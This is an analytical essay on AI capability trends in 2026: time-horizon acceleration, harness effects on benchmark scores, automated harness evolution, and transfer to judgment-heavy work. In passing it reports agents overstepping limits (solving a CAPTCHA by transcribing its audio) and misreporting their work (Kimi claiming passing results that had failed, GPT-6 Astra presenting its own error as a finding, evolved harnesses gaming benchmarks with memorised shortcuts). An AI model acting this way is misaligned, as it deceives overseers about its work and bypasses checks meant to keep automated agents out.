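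The usual starting date is also suspect because people chose it after seeing the graph. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a researcher at a leading AI company describes two trends, with "flaky" figures before 2024 and a fairly clean four-month doubling afterwards. The researcher's reason is sensible, since very short tasks are hard to time accurately, but anyone who searches a noisy graph for an upturn will probably find one. Epoch's comparison is less exposed to this problem because Epoch separated reasoning models from other models and then tested its predictions on later results. However, Epoch designed the comparison after many people had noticed the acceleration, and there were no reasoning models to fit a line to before September 2024.

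Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. The best horizons crossed most of that range between late 2023 and early 2025, so some of the apparent growth in 2024 may have required little improvement in the models. But growth did not slow once horizons had passed 30 minutes. On Time Horizon 1.1, the horizon rose from 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is a doubling every 117 days. The rise from there to Opus 4.5 was slightly faster and much harder to achieve. If anything, Nguyen and Fithian's correction suggests that the acceleration came later than the graph shows, because it reduces the progress made in 2024 but barely changes the progress made in 2025.

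Those who doubt the break can also cite the original graph, on which a single exponential curve fitted the years 2019 to 2025 with an R² of 0.98. This is weaker evidence of a constant rate than it seems, because R² compares the errors with the total variation in the data, and horizons grew from seconds to hours over those six years. With that much growth, R² could easily be 0.98 even if the rate had doubled. If a horizon doubled twice a year for five years and four times in the sixth, a straight line through its logarithm would still have an R² of about 0.99. With two years at the faster rate, R² would be about 0.97.

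Small samples can also support the opposite conclusion, that growth is slowing. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-shaped curve to 15 record-setting models, the last from November 2025, and estimates that growth was fastest on 6 June 2025. The S-curve had a much smaller average squared error than METR's exponential, 27 against 340. However, the paper calculates errors on the horizons rather than on their logarithms, so the few longest horizons dominate the result. An S-curve also reaches half its final height when it is growing fastest. The best horizons in June 2025 were around an hour and a half, so this curve should level off at roughly three hours. Opus 4.5 soon exceeded that, and by late 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours, a gap too large to be explained by METR's change of tasks.

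Ge and colleagues also propose a model in which a system's horizon depends on its basic ability multiplied by a factor for reasoning. On a logarithmic scale the two add, so the arrival of reasoning would raise the trend line at once and further improvements in reasoning would steepen it, which is the pattern Epoch found. Ge and colleagues present this as a reason to expect a plateau when the gains from reasoning run out, but that prediction also assumes that no other improvement takes over. For 2024 and 2025, their model and Epoch's best curve describe much the same history.

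Despite these objections, the most likely explanation is still that steady progress sped up. On METR's tasks, the doubling time fell from around seven months to around three or four, some time between early 2024 and early 2025. There may also have been a jump, but that is harder to establish because Epoch's estimate of its size depends on where two lines fitted to a handful of models start.

### Another acceleration at Anthropic

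The same question came up again in November 2026, over a different set of models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that this estimate compares the period since October 2025 with March 2024 to October 2025, and has an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. The earlier period already includes the first reasoning models, so this increase would be on top of the one that Epoch measured.

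METR plotted models' scores on a capability index, and a reader redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) to test whether a one-time jump could explain the trend. The redrawn line jumps at the Mythos models and then rises at 1.63 times its previous slope. This line fits the points well, but a jump with no change in slope does not, as METR had already argued. If dprkay is right, some of the twofold acceleration was a one-time jump, and the lasting increase in pace is less than twofold. Outsiders cannot do much more to settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, and METR says much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations.

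### The inflection of November 2025

Programmers' accounts of a sudden change describe a particular month rather than a trend. The remark about an "invisible capability line" comes from Willison (2026), who wrote on 4 January that GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 had crossed it in November. Fowler names the same two models. In later accounts, Willison replaces GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.1 and its coding versions, which OpenAI released in November. The slip is minor, but it shows that people's memories of such moments can be imprecise.

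If these reports reflected a real leap in capability, it should show up in the time horizons. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 and Opus 4.5 on 24 November, 109 days later. On Time Horizon 1.1, GPT-5's horizon was 214 minutes, and doubling every 89 days would have raised the best horizon to about 500 minutes by the time Opus 4.5 appeared. Opus 4.5 measured 320, well below that trend. On the first suite, it reached 289 minutes, almost exactly on the trend since 2024, which predicts 276. The estimates show no sign of a leap, though METR's interval for Opus 4.5 is too wide to rule one out.

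Willison, too, describes an incremental gain in capability rather than a leap. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (2026), a talk from September, Willison calls the November models "incremental improvements" on their predecessors, but says coding agents went from often making mistakes to being "reliable enough to use on a day-to-day basis". In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026), Willison explains that Claude Code was already nine months old, but he had not been using it every day because correcting its mistakes took up too much of the time it saved. With Opus 4.5, the first result was usually right.

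A rough calculation shows how a moderate gain could have this effect. On METR's first suite, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes, compared with 122 for Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released a few weeks earlier. If METR's curve relating success to task length has a typical slope, that gain raises the success rate on a one-hour task from about 64% to 79%. Suppose a successful attempt takes the programmer 20 minutes of instructions and review, while a failed one takes two and a half hours, because the programmer must untangle the agent's work and then do the task. Delegating a one-hour task then takes slightly more than an hour on average with the older model and about 47 minutes with the newer one. These times are invented, but any programmer for whom agents had almost saved time would have found that they suddenly did. Someone who had used only Anthropic's models would also have noticed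 a larger gain than the industry's best models had made, since GPT-5 had already passed Sonnet 4.5 on that suite.

The December holidays, which Fowler and Willison both mention, probably made the change feel more abrupt. Busy programmers had a couple of weeks to try the new agents, so many of them discovered what the agents could do at the same time, whether or not the agents had improved especially quickly that month.

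By November 2026, Willison counted three inflection points in a year. The second came in June and July with Claude Fable 5, which could solve many problems by persisting, given a clear goal and the right tools. The third came in September and October, when models became good at 3D modelling and game development. In August, Willison had been somewhat relieved that AI could not design an enjoyable game. By October, Opus 5.5 had turned one of Willison's dull strategy games into an entertaining one after 12 hours of playtesting and adjustments. Willison was still unsure whether Fable 5.2 was a fourth inflection point or another incremental improvement.

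Steady improvement should produce a history like this, because each kind of work has its own capability threshold and models cross them at different times. Faster improvement shortens the time between crossings. One programmer's impressions cannot rule out a real jump at one of them, and dprkay's reading of the Anthropic data suggests that Mythos, the model on which Fable 5 was based, may have been such a jump. For November 2025, though, a threshold effect explains both the enthusiasm and the unremarkable measurements. Crossing that threshold mattered to anyone deciding whether to use an agent, but it adds very little to the slope change as evidence for premise (1), because a forecaster who already accepted the faster trend should have expected the crossing at about that time.

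## How much of the measured gain comes from the harness?

The programmers who were impressed in November 2025 were using a new model inside Claude Code, and their experience couldn't show how much of the improvement came from each. Premise (2) depends on the answer, and so does the prospect of further gains, because gains that came mostly from better harnesses might stop once developers had found the good designs. Experiments that vary the harness but keep the same model have found effects ranging from undetectable to 74 points. This problem affects time horizons less than most scores, because METR measures them mainly with its own general-purpose harnesses.

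### What each part of a harness does to a score

Tools determine which actions a model can take and how it has to request them. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 300 tasks based on everyday office and software work. One small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, averaged 65.1 out of 100 in the OpenCode harness and 25.9 in Goose. Part of the gap arose because Qwen kept requesting a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have. Other models read the files by running ordinary commands. Extra tools can also lower performance. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites the software company Vercel, which cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2 and saw its success rate rise from 80% to 100%.

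An agent's performance also depends heavily on what information the model receives when something goes wrong. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the open model Kimi K3 on the same image-editing task in two harnesses. Both times, Kimi started the image editor in a way that left it waiting indefinitely for input. The harness openJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then worked out its mistake, found that by luck the stuck command had already saved the image, and finished in 11 minutes. The harness PI sets no time limit on commands, so Kimi received no message and was still waiting when the task's 40 minutes ran out.

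Retries and continuation prompts rescue runs that stop early. When a model reached its output limit, PI ended the run, but openJiuwen prompted the model to continue, and 48 of the 100 runs it resumed this way scored above zero. An automatic prompt to continue can also lead a model to overstep. On one task, GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors, and in three harnesses it stopped and asked the user to deal with it. In two of them the attempt ended there and scored zero. In openJiuwen, which sent a standard message to keep working, the model installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the test and completed the task. The benchmark gave this run a higher score, but many employers would not consider it better performance.

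Context management controls what the model can still read late in a long task. Yao and colleagues inspected 237 runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the Nanobot harness and found that in 38 of them, Nanobot had replaced tool results with a notice before the model saw them. In one of these runs, the model went back to its source files and read them in small pieces, and it did not start writing code until its 46th request.

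Planning prompts tell a model to keep a to-do list or check its work. They can help it keep track of a long job, but they don't ensure a good result. METR watched Opus 4.5 follow a four-step plan in Claude Code, find at the last step that its solution was poor, and submit it anyway. A reminder to check the work also doesn't help if the model keeps using a faulty test. Kimi had to design a games console whose video output matched a reference exactly. When openJiuwen prompted it to verify the result, it applied the same faulty test for seven more turns, then reported a perfect match even though 123 of 61,440 pixels were wrong.

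A sub-agent is a separate run of a model that handles part of the job. Claude Code can start one to search a large codebase, so the search doesn't fill the main agent's context. Triframe, one of METR's harnesses, uses sub-agents before every action. One gives advice, several propose actions and others rate the proposals. The harness then carries out only the highest-rated proposal. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that adding a search sub-agent raised scores on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long software tasks, by 2.1 to 2.2 points.

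Sampling several attempts raises a score without improving any single attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave three models five attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line problems. The models averaged 67.6% on a single attempt. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, five attempts would have solved over 99% of the tasks. The models solved 82.0% on average, because a model tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly. Reaching 82.0% also required the benchmark's own tests to identify the successful attempts. When the models had to choose among their own attempts, the average rose only from 68.2% to 72.3%.

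All these additions use tokens, and an agent that runs out of tokens fails even if its plan was good. Beyond some point, a larger budget makes little difference. METR raised the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed.

### Dividing a gain between model and harness

Suppose an old model and a new one each attempt the same benchmark in both an old harness and a new one. The scores below are invented.

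| | Old harness | New harness | Gain from the new harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| New model | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Gain from the new model | 20 | 30 | |

A company that replaces both the model and the harness gains 40 points. The harness seems to be worth 10 of those points and the model 30 if the company replaces the harness first, but each seems to be worth 20 if it replaces the model first. Both accounts are correct, because the new harness adds 10 points with the old model, the new model adds 20 in the old harness, and the other 10 appear only when the company has both. Statisticians call those last 10 points the interaction (80 − 60 − 50 + 40 = 10). Splitting them evenly would give 15 points to the harness and 25 to the model, but that split is a convention that no experiment could confirm.

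Readers who compare last year's best agent with this year's usually have only two scores, like the 40 and the 80, so they can't make any of these calculations. METR's graph is closer to a single column of the table, because METR has run most models in Triframe, in a plain loop called ReAct, or in an older harness much like ReAct. The column is not entirely uniform, since METR developed Triframe for o1-preview and chooses between its harnesses. Still, improvements to Claude Code and Codex cannot have raised time horizons that METR measured without them.

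### Experiments that found large effects

The broadest public data come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), which covers 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks, with more than one harness on several of the benchmarks. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, a harness designed for repairing software beat a general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons. Zhang, Xu and colleagues take some of the largest gaps from the same leaderboard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in the specialised harness and 34% in the general one, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. The leaderboard paper's most striking cost comparison is less informative about harnesses, because the two agents also used different models. On a web-browsing benchmark, one agent cost $1,577 to test and the other $171, with nearly the same accuracy.

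Gundlach and colleagues reanalysed the leaderboard's data and found that changing the harness could make the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so in the best cases a new harness saves as much as about two years of falling prices. They also predicted each score from the benchmark and the price of the run, which gave an adjusted R² of 0.519. Adding which harness was used improved the prediction more than adding which model was used.

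That result concerns performance at a given price, so it doesn't show that the harness matters more than the model in general. Stronger models often cost more to run, so adjusting for price removes some of the difference between models. The size of the harness effects also depends on the baseline, which was one particular general-purpose harness. Gundlach and colleagues say that a baseline without tools would have made the other harnesses look far better, and that some of the specialised harnesses may suit only their own benchmarks.

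In a more controlled test, Zhang, Xu and colleagues gave three models the same 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified in three harnesses. The minimal harness had no retries, context compression or output checks. The improved one added retries, compression and simpler tool descriptions, and the full one also added self-checking and the ability to return to an earlier state. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

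| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved it by only 2.5 to 5. The design made this outcome likely, because the models chosen were already close together on a coding leaderboard and one harness lacked most of its useful parts. With 100 problems, a gap of two or three points between models may also be due to chance. More importantly, the models all came from the same few months and none dated from 2024, so the result does not show that harnesses contributed more than models to the progress of the previous two years.

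*Harness-Bench* tested a wider range of models and, apart from Qwen, found smaller effects. For the other nine models, the gap between the best and worst harness on its 274 text-based tasks was 5.0 to 9.5 points. Much of this gap came from Nanobot, which was the worst harness for most of them. Without Nanobot, the gaps for the three GPT-5.6 models shrink to about 3 points. When all ten models used OpenCode, their scores spanned nearly 12 points. *Doc2Harness* (2026) reports a more even balance on Claw-SWE-Bench, another software benchmark, where the choice of harness shifted scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4.

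Strong recent models can still be very sensitive to the harness. On Terminal-Bench 4, a newer and harder set of command-line tasks, Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 solved 57% in the harness OpenHands but only 30% in PI. GPT-6 Astra solved 49% in OpenHands and 60% in PI, so which model scored higher depended on the harness. Each model attempted each task only once, but Claude's two scores differ by 17 tasks out of 63, too many to attribute to chance.

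### Experiments that found small ones

In February 2026, METR tested whether its harnesses were holding models back. It measured the time horizons of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, then compared them with results from its own harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of random resamples of the results, essentially a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so it was probably a little worse, though the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not found major improvements either.

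Horizon estimates are too noisy for this test to exclude a gain of 10% or 20%. But if Claude Code had doubled the horizon of Opus 4.5, it should have won far more than half of the resamples. METR attributes the lack of a clear gain to companies having built Claude Code and Codex for people who check the work and reply. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, though there was no user to reply. METR also used the ordinary version of GPT-5, and thinks the version that OpenAI trained for Codex might have done better in Codex, though probably not by more than a factor of two.

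Two open models gave a similar result on a different benchmark. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. For a given model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, or four tasks, and only the largest gap was clearly more than chance. Tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. Each harness also had its own typical failures, whichever model it ran. For example, Goose's failures were mostly reasoning errors, while OpenCode's runs tended to idle until time ran out.

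### Why the results conflict

Most of the large effects come from comparisons with a harness that lacks something the task needs. A model that can't read files, recover from a failed command or remember its instructions will do badly however capable it is, and adding the missing part lets it use ability it already had. METR's harnesses are simple but have no obvious gap like this, so Claude Code had little to fix.

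How much the harness matters depends just as much on the task. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran several models through the same four harnesses on six benchmarks. On a benchmark that tests planning over very long contexts, the model MiniMax M3 averaged 12.7 in PI and 87.0 in Codex, the 74-point difference mentioned earlier. On a benchmark of customer-service conversations, the same model scored between 45 and 51 in all four harnesses, and its lowest score was in Codex. Either benchmark alone would have given a misleading estimate of the harness's effect.

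Token budgets explain how Vats and Golev could find similar scores despite enormous differences in cost. If one harness needs 100,000 tokens to solve a typical task and another needs 4 million, both succeed under a limit of 10 million. Under a limit of 1 million, the second fails almost every time and scores much lower. Using more tokens does not reliably help, however. Kapoor and colleagues compared higher and lower reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and in 21 of them the extra effort left accuracy unchanged or reduced it.

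Models also differ in what they need from a harness. GPT-6 Astra sets its own time limits on more than half of the commands it runs in PI, so PI's lack of a default limit does it little harm. Kimi K3 often left a required part out of its editing requests, and 48 of its runs ended early because OpenHands stops a run after several identical failures. It avoided this error in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files. In *Harness-Bench*, models with higher average scores tended to vary less between harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.76 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). That fits the idea that better models can work around worse harnesses, but Claude Opus 5's 27-point drop in PI is a large exception.

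### Does training tie a model to its harness?

A company can train a model inside the harness its customers will use, so that the model trains with the same tools and messages. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could do this with Claude Code. They note that Claude models scored exceptionally well in that harness on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, but they call this explanation speculative. If the explanation is right, asking how much of an agent's score comes from the model might seem pointless, since neither the model nor the harness would work properly without the other.

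There is good evidence that such training changes how well a model fits a harness. Li and colleagues describe Polar, a training system whose developers used reinforcement learning to train the same model in different harnesses. The model gained 0.6 points in Qwen Code, its own maker's harness, and 22.6 in Codex. It had presumably already learned most of how to use Qwen Code, and much of its gain in Codex may have come from becoming familiar with Codex. Li and colleagues also cite Kim and colleagues, who found that agents trained in a minimal harness became much worse when their tools changed. An apparent improvement in a model may therefore come partly from practice with one harness.

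But the leading models don't consistently do best in their makers' harnesses, as they should if training had made model and harness inseparable. Claude Opus 5 scored highest in Claude Code on two of Li and colleagues' three benchmarks, by 3.5 and 1.1 points, but on Terminal-Bench 4 it scored 7.9 points higher in OpenHands. GPT-6 Astra did not get its best score in Codex on any of the three. METR's tie between Claude Code and ReAct also suggests that model and harness are separable. Researchers can still swap either part and measure the result. Joint training enlarges the interaction, the share of the gain that belongs to neither part alone (10 points in the invented example), and so makes it more important to test a model in several harnesses.

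### Can models improve their own harnesses?

Agents are good at writing software, so developers can use them to improve harnesses. In automated harness improvement, an agent attempts a set of tasks, a model reads the records and edits the prompts, tools or control code, and the agent tries again. The cycle repeats, and developers keep the version with the best score. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) used GPT-5.4 for every role in this cycle and raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0% without changing the model. If this worked generally, harnesses could keep improving as quickly as software can be revised.

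The final score may overstate the gain because it came from the same 89 tasks on which the harness had evolved. Wang and colleagues tested a version of the method that could not fetch ready-made harnesses from elsewhere. They evolved harnesses on 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, chose the best one using 10 others, and measured the result on 34 tasks not used in either step. The average score for three models was 63.2% both before and after. When they used the same tasks for evolution and scoring, the evolved harness averaged 69.7% on a single attempt, against 67.6% for the original. Making five attempts in the original harness and using the tests to pick the successes gave 82.0%.

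Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, worked out where such gains come from. They divided each one into three parts:

gain = O + T + G

T is the improvement from giving the original harness as much computing power per task as the evolved one uses. O is how far the evolved harness's score falls when researchers disable the shortcuts they can find in it, such as memorised answers. G is the rest of the gain, and it is an upper limit on real improvement because the researchers may have missed some shortcuts. Of 25 combinations of method, model and benchmark, 21 produced a statistically significant gain. On average, shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computing power for 14%, which leaves at most about a third for better design.

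In one extreme shortcut, the evolved harness for a very small Qwen model solved every practice task on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, without ever calling the language model. The harness had grown from 66 lines of code to 503 and contained a table of where 47 kinds of object usually are. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, raised its own score on a mathematics benchmark by 48.6 points, but Ding and colleagues attribute the entire gain to shortcuts. It gained nothing on SWE-bench Verified. Smaller models did make gains on SWE-bench that passed the test for shortcuts, but in two of those cases the new harness did worse than the old one on fresh problems.

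More careful methods may do better. *HarnessCompass* (2026) allows only harness edits that are not specific to a task, and reports better results on new tasks than earlier methods. *SoL-Pi* (2026) searches for harnesses that use fewer tokens, and has preliminary evidence that the savings carry over. In both papers, the developers tested their own methods, and *SoL-Pi* concerns token use more than ability.

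The most impressive results come from agents that rebuild their harness for each task. Wang and colleagues also used ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 games whose rules the player has to discover, scored by how efficiently the agent completes them compared with people. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 in a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could revise its notes, instructions and tools as it played, with the same limit on moves. GPT-5.6 Terra improved from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote small programs, such as one that compares successive screens to find what a move changed. These results suggest that models can equip themselves for unfamiliar work when they get constant feedback, much as people do when they start a new job. They are not evidence that harnesses in general are getting better, because a tool made for one game may be useless in the next.

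### Progress or catch-up?

A harness improvement counts as progress towards human-level AI if it also helps with work that nobody tuned it for. A time limit on commands qualifies because it will help an agent with almost any job on a computer, but the ALFWorld table does not. Many of the largest gains come from fixing faults, and a developer can fix each fault only once. These gains are real progress, but they are a one-off catch-up that would appear as a step up on a graph of capability.

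That shift is probably modest compared with the whole trend. Between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the best time horizon on METR's second suite, measured with METR's own harnesses, doubled about six and a half times. If better harnesses could double every horizon, which is more than METR found for Claude Code or Codex, they would add one doubling to those six and a half. At the recent pace, models would then reach a given horizon three or four months earlier, a one-time gain. Harnesses could contribute much more to scores on other benchmarks, where each company may use its own.

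Harnesses can speed up progress in a lasting way only if developers or models keep finding improvements that carry over to new work. Gundlach and colleagues expect harnesses to remain important or become more so, but they have too little data over time to say whether harnesses have been improving steadily or how much room for improvement is left. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that better models will not make harnesses unnecessary, and point out that as its models improved, Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code instead of removing them. This shows that companies still find harness work worthwhile, but not that each redesign adds as much as the last.

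A harness can also contribute only so much when nobody has specified what good work looks like. Li and colleagues examined all 45 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks that Kimi K3 failed in openJiuwen, its best harness. In 35 of them, the agent finished normally and wrote a closing report stating that the work met all the requirements.

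## Do gains on checkable tasks carry over to judgment and real work?

When Kimi K3 wrongly reported that its work met every requirement, the benchmark's tests caught the mistake immediately. In most workplaces, someone would have had to review the work to find it. Nearly all the gains described so far come from tasks with such tests, but premise (3) also requires gains on work without them.

Checkable tasks differ from judgment and real work in three ways. Open-ended tasks, such as choosing a research question, have no test that can settle whether the answer is good. Real workplaces are messier than benchmarks, with vague requests, missing files and colleagues who change their minds, even where a program could grade the result. And employers usually need dependable success, whereas a time horizon normally measures the length of task an agent completes half the time. Progress on one doesn't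 guarantee progress on the others.

### Mathematics in 2026

The most impressive results come from mathematics. In 2025, AI models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, but none solved the hardest problem. In July 2026, several systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42. In an August review of the year's milestones on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra adds that agents had recently found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open research questions. Formal proof checkers, programs that accept a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, had verified them. In October, OpenAI released more results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

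These results show that agents can solve problems too difficult to place on METR's scale, which measures a task by how long people take to complete it. Nobody had completed these problems, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

The results are much weaker evidence about how often an agent succeeds. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of proving a certain theorem on any one attempt. If the attempts are independent, it has a 95% chance of producing at least one valid proof in 300 attempts, and a proof checker can identify a valid proof with almost no effort. If an agent wrote 300 business plans and three were good, its employer would have to read through them to find the good ones. The mathematical results therefore show the best that agents can do, which may be far better than what they usually do.

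These results also give little evidence of judgment, because mathematicians had already decided that the open questions were worth asking. One of Cotra's milestones, which was closer to a mathematician's whole job, required an AI to write from scratch a paper that a top journal or conference could publish. Cotra thought the summer's results had met this milestone "in spirit", but several people replied that agents could not explain their research well enough to write the paper.

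Checking results can also take a lot of work. OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts the day after releasing them, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It revised 14 others the same day. A computer can check a fully formal proof, but people have to check an interpretation of an experiment.

### METR's judgment tasks

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that call for judgment in AI research. In one, according to Newsroom America, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. A program cannot do this scoring, because an evaluation can run without errors and still measure nothing worth knowing. The researchers considered none of the designs useful.

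In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had included a similar exercise, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, in its pre-release tests of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). The exercise comes from a dataset of conceptual arguments with ratings. Such ratings are opinions, so a model that disagrees with them may occasionally be right. Designers of an AI that must choose between research proposals can't avoid this problem, because the quality of a proposal is also a matter of opinion until someone tries it.

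Newsroom America also reports that METR rates newer models, including Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. If none of the designs was useful to METR's staff, this bar must be lower than usefulness. The change is still an improvement, though two verbal ratings are too little to measure its pace. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

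A single model can do well on checkable tasks and still show poor judgment. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had evaluated. On a more open-ended research task, the same model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions in difficult software tasks, so its errors of judgment affected checkable work too. By September, METR (2026) considered Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but still thought it probably could not fully automate AI research and development.

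### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own staff

Epoch AI ran a broader test on work its employees do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The models had to gather the context, use tools and meet the standards Epoch applies to its staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Each task has a rubric listing what acceptable work must do, and a model's score is the share of those requirements it meets. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task to the model.

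In October, the test covered six models and five categories of work. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of their outputs if an employee had submitted it. Models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment or learning a style from examples. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to work from, but cluttered its own with too much information. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

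Hong and colleagues point out that a score of 65% doesn't mean a model is 65% of the way to replacing a person, since the remaining items may be the hardest. Another reason is statistical. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. At 65%, it meets all ten about 1% of the time. At 82%, it does so 14% of the time, and at 95%, 60% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, but in general a steady rise in average quality produces little usable work for a long time and then a lot of it quickly. Epoch has already seen this with basic charts. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

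Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including newer ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met Epoch's standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models met a contractor's standard in analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the main findings.

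Models also rated their own output above better work by people, which is a serious obstacle to closing the gap. An agent that can't recognise a better research plan lacks a signal like the failed tests that prompt a coding agent to try again, so more attempts will not help it much. However, these results come from one small research organisation, whose own staff set the standard, and may not carry over to jobs with more routine or more contact with other people.

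### How agents perform inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can observe agents doing real work on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete tasks delegated by researchers without human intervention. The first two rows of this table show those estimates, as The Rundown AI reports them. The last two are rough calculations that apply METR's formula to the estimates, treating the tasks in the two ranges as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

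| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

Agents improved quickly on long tasks. In October they completed a larger share of 4-to-8-hour tasks than they had of 2-to-4-hour tasks in March. Their success rate also fell more slowly with task length in October, so the 50% horizon (the task length at which they succeed half the time) more than doubled while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% figures are extrapolations to tasks much shorter than those in the data, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

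OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they delegated. If they learned to pick tasks that suit agents, success rates would rise even without better models. If they began delegating harder tasks of the same length, the rates would understate how much the models had improved. The published rates are not enough to separate these effects.

Slow progress at 80% matters because most jobs consist of many tasks. Coey's *On Jaggedness* treats agentic work as a sequence in which every task has to succeed, so one weak task can hold back the whole. An agent with a 99% chance of success on each of nine tasks and a 50% chance on a tenth would finish all ten 46% of the time. Perfecting the nine would raise this only to 50%, but raising the weak one to 90% would raise it to 82%. In research, the weak task is often one that requires judgment.

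An earlier OpenAI post, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), announced in September that the company had met its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate, so a system could meet it while succeeding on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. People at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* notes that agent use had grown across the stages of research, but agents were still rarely used for high-level planning.

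Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development, though agents are automating some components with people still involved.

### Naam's critique

Naam uses the two companies' data to argue against extrapolating from METR's graph. Naam calculates that the extrapolated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam's lower ratios, 33 and 41, are fairer because they compare each company's agents with the same models' benchmark scores. Naam adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. Naam thinks the gap exists because benchmarks need tasks that a program can grade, and those tasks tend to be clear-cut.

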